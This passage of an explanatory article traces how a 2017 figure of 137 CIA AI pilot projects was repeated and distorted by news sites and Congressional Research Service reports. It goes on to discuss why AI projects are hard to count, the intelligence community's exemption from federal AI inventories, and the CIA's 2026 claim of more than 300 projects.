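| Arab News (AFP) | 137 | "Different AI projects", many with Silicon Valley developers | A major focus of spy agencies' AI work in general |
| Futurism | 137 | Projects, "a large portion" of them with Silicon Valley developers | The programs "have taken to social media" |
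| IBTimes UK | "Over 137", elsewhere 137 | Projects "as part of 'In-Q-Tel'" | AI that could track "your" posts |
| KoDDoS | 137 | An "army" of programs | Tracking of US citizens' posts |

AFP made two small changes. Its reporter wrongly gave Meyerriecks's title as "deputy director for technology development", and all three websites repeated the error. The reporter also wrote "projects" instead of "pilot projects", which mattered more because anyone who relied on AFP could not tell that these were trials.

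The story was about US spy agencies in general, and most of it was not about Meyerriecks. A sentence calling the search for patterns in sources such as social media "a major focus" came after her examples and some remarks by officials of other agencies, and before the comments by Gartin and Hurst. Read carefully, that sentence is about AI in intelligence work as a whole, but a hurried reader could easily think it is about the 137 projects.

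Futurism's article almost certainly relied mainly on AFP's story, which contains every quotation it uses. But it says that "these AI programs" were combing through what people post online, a link that AFP had not made. The writer also claimed, without naming a source, that "a massive percentage" of the CIA's data came from social media, and nothing in AFP's story supports this. Because the article leaves out Meyerriecks's objection to black boxes, the programs sound finished and already in use.

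The mistakes at IBTimes UK are harder to excuse, because its writer cited both Futurism and Defense One, whose reporter covered the panel. The article quotes Meyerriecks's "We have that in pockets", which should have suggested that the work was early and patchy, but the headline was about tracking posts. The writer also described the projects as part of In-Q-Tel, perhaps after misreading a passage about the CIA's work with the firm. In-Q-Tel is a separate company, so the agency's pilots could not all be part of it. The writer does acknowledge that it was not clear whose posts the CIA monitored.

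KoDDoS wrote that the posts to be monitored were those of "US citizens", most likely because earlier stories had used the word "you". Futurism had written of "what you post online" and IBTimes UK of "your social media posts", both addressing readers in general. An American reader, or a blogger writing for Americans, would take "you" to mean Americans. Further down, the KoDDoS post says there was "no hint as to whose posts will be monitored", which contradicts its first sentence.

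The blogger credited KoDDoS's information to Futurism and claimed that Meyerriecks had revealed it to that site. But the post also wrongly places the programs in In-Q-Tel, as IBTimes UK's article does and Futurism's does not, so the blogger had probably read both. The post turned Robert Cardillo's hope of automating 75% of analysts' tasks at a different agency into a prediction that efficiency "could improve by over 75%".

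The CIA may still have had pilots that analysed social media, and Gartin's remarks make this plausible, but these articles are not evidence of it. The writers had no information about the projects beyond what AFP and Defense One had printed, so finding the claim on three websites does not mean that three sources confirmed it.

### The report to Congress

The Congressional Research Service, which prepares background reports for members of Congress, repeated the figure in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. In April 2018 the report listed the CIA as having "137 projects in development that leverage AI in some capacity" and cited Tucker's Defense One article in a footnote. Daniel Hoadley, a US Air Force fellow at the service, wrote the first edition that year, and the analyst Kelley Sayler later updated it.

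This use of the number was more careful than any of the websites'. "In some capacity" is about as loose as Tucker's "directly related to", and readers could use the footnote to check the date. But the word "pilot" was missing again. "In development" is not a good substitute, since a pilot may test a product that a company has already finished. Hoadley also gave terrorist attacks and civil unrest as examples of what the projects were meant to predict, whereas Meyerriecks's reported example was a North Korean launch. The example of unrest may have come from the CIA's earlier public claims about forecasting it.

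By 30 January 2019 the Congressional Research Service had changed the sentence to read that the CIA "alone" had "around 140 projects in development", for tasks such as image recognition and predictive analytics. Rounding 137 to 140 was harmless in itself, but it made the number harder to trace, because a reader who searched for "140" would not find Meyerriecks. Readers could also mistake it for a new, slightly higher estimate.

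The Congressional Research Service repeated the sentence about the CIA's AI projects in its report of 21 November 2019, citing the same Defense One article from September 2017. The edition of 10 November 2020 kept the sentence and its footnote, by which time the count was more than three years old.

Other numbers in the report did change. The 2018 edition put the Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI at just over $600 million for the 2016 fiscal year. The November 2019 edition added a figure of $927 million for 2020, and the Congressional Research Service's 2020 edition replaced that with $2.5 billion for 2021, which included spending on autonomy. A reader who saw up-to-date figures for the Pentagon would reasonably assume that the CIA's figure was up to date too.

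Stating an old count in the present tense is riskier for pilot projects than for most things, because pilots are supposed to end. If a typical one lasted a year, almost none of Meyerriecks's 137 would still have been running in November 2019. Some would have become tools in daily use and others would have failed. The CIA might have started 30 new ones by then, or 400. Readers therefore had no way to correct the outdated figure, which might have been much too high or much too low.

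On 2 December 2019 Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, quoted the report's line about "around 140 projects" in his post *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS*. He named the report and gave its date, November 2019, but left out the footnote, which was the only sign that the count was older. Anyone who read only his post would probably have assumed that the count was also from November 2019.

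The research service also changed Meyerriecks's objection to black boxes. The 2018 edition described her as worried that a risk-averse culture would keep national leaders from accepting AI's analysis. Later editions attributed this culture to "the defense establishment", although she worked for the CIA. She did see winning leaders' trust as a challenge, but the report treated their caution as the problem, when much of her point was that the software had not yet earned that trust.

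### Why AI projects are hard to count

The same report contains good reasons to distrust any total of this kind, including the lack of a definition of AI. In 2018 Congress told the Secretary of Defense to produce one by 13 August 2019, but in November 2020 the research service wrote that the US government still had no official definition. The working definition that the law used for its own purposes was broad enough to cover any system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data.

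The report also warned that buying AI would mostly not produce "countable objects". An agency can count aircraft because each one is separate, but an algorithm usually goes into a larger system, where it may be one component among hundreds. Two honest officials could disagree about whether a mapping program with a small image-recognition feature is an AI project.

Even when people agree that something is AI, they have to decide where one project stops and the next begins. Suppose engineers write a program that finds vehicles in video, and three offices each adapt it twice, once to find trucks and once to find boats. The same work is one project if you count programs, three if you count offices using it, and six if you count adaptations.

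According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's inspector general found in June 2020 that each military service defined AI differently, and that definitions sometimes varied within a single service. As a result, the services were inconsistent about which projects they reported to the Pentagon's central AI office. The inspector general recommended setting up a process to count AI projects accurately.

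The research service nevertheless listed over 600 active AI projects for the Pentagon and around 140 for the CIA in the same editions. These figures do not establish that the Pentagon was doing about four times as much AI work. The Pentagon's total counted "active" projects, apparently came from a 2019 podcast interview, and depended on definitions that its own services did not share. The CIA's was a two-year-old count of pilots from a conference panel.

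### The public inventories and the CIA's exemption

Civilian agencies in the United States must now publish lists of their AI uses, but the CIA is exempt. The requirement comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memorandum by Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum requires each agency to inventory its AI uses at least once a year and post a public version on its website, but exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence community, which includes the CIA. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) repeats the exemption and applies it to both the public inventory and the confidential version that agencies send to OMB.

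The exemption means the CIA does not have to disclose much of what reporters did not learn in 2017. A civilian agency may have to state what problem each use of AI is meant to solve, what the system produces, which company supplied it, and when a pilot began. It also has to say whether the use is in development, on trial, in operation or retired. Agencies can withhold sensitive entries, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. The rules do not prevent the CIA from keeping a similar list for itself, and Meyerriecks's phrase "by current count" suggests that someone there had one.

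The civilian inventories also show that such totals are unstable even under common rules. OMB tells agencies to use the 2018 law's definition of AI, and it defines a "use case" and each stage of development. But the 2024 total was 1,700 when the government first published it and rose to 2,133 as the list was updated, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology.

For 2025 the agencies reported 3,611 uses. FedScoop called this an increase of nearly 70%, while ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* said that the total had more than doubled. The two articles probably used different totals for 2024, since the rise is 69% from the revised total and 112% from the original one. About 9% of the 2025 entries were for uses that agencies had already retired, so the total was larger than the number of systems in operation.

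The rules can also lower totals. OMB lets agencies report common uses of commercial software, such as summarising a report or drafting a document, once for the whole agency. A tool used by thousands of employees may therefore add no more to the total than a trial in one office.

### More than 300 projects

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave a newer total in a speech on 9 April 2026 at a conference on AI and intelligence held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

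As in 2017, others began repeating the claims at once. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by the organiser, SCSP, said the CIA "is already managing" over 300 projects, although that total was for the previous year. It also called the intelligence report "AI-assisted", which could mean much less than "generated". Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, another version of the Defense One article, said the agency had "recently" used AI this way, which leaves it unclear whether the report dates from 2025 or 2026.

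On 17 April Semafor ran the headline *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), although neither Defense One nor SCSP had reported that no humans took part. A report could be called "generated" even if one analyst chose the material and another corrected the software's draft. In its last line, Semafor wrote only that the report "may be" the first written with no human involvement. No one reported what the document was about, who read it or whether anyone edited it.

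The rest of the speech makes the stronger reading less likely. Ellis said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against the agency's standards, but that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He said it could be as much as a decade before officers managed teams of AI agents. If the agency had already let software write reports alone, he would probably have described its plans differently.

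The later total of more than 300 is at least 2.2 times the 137 reported about eight years earlier. If the two totals measured the same thing, the number of projects would have grown about 10% a year. This seems slow for a period in which AI improved so much, especially since the civilian inventories grew 69% in a single year. The CIA's use of AI quite possibly grew much faster than its number of projects.

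One reason is that projects can get bigger. By April 2025 the CIA had put generative AI tools, which produce text or other material on request, on its top secret systems, according to The Washington Times (2025). Such a tool might serve thousands of officers, whereas a pilot in 2017 might have served five, but each would count as one project. The agency's AI office also wants to remove duplicates. If it merged ten similar projects into one shared tool, the total would fall by nine even if more people used AI than before.

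The rise could also be smaller than it looks. Meyerriecks counted pilots, while Ellis reportedly said "projects", which might include pilots, systems in development and tools in daily use. If the CIA had, say, 60 AI tools in regular use in 2017 that she didn't count, a comparable total for that year would have been nearly 200, and the increase only about 50%. Officials may also have become more willing to call ordinary data analysis AI once the term was fashionable and their leaders wanted more AI.

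The CIA was probably running more AI projects in 2025 than in 2017, because only a large change in how projects were counted could explain the whole difference between the two totals. But the totals don't show that it was doing twice as much with AI, spending twice as much on it or getting twice the benefit.

The Congressional Research Service's figure of around 140, printed in 2019 and 2020, is Meyerriecks's 2017 total of 137 rounded up. A reader could easily mistake it for a separate count and conclude that the number barely changed for three years, then rose sharply to more than 300 in 2025.

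John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, described the agency's "widespread adoption of AI" on 30 June 2026, according to the text that the CIA published, but he did not give a newer total for its AI projects. When discussing how fast the agency now buys things, he said it had made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, but he did not say how many involved AI.
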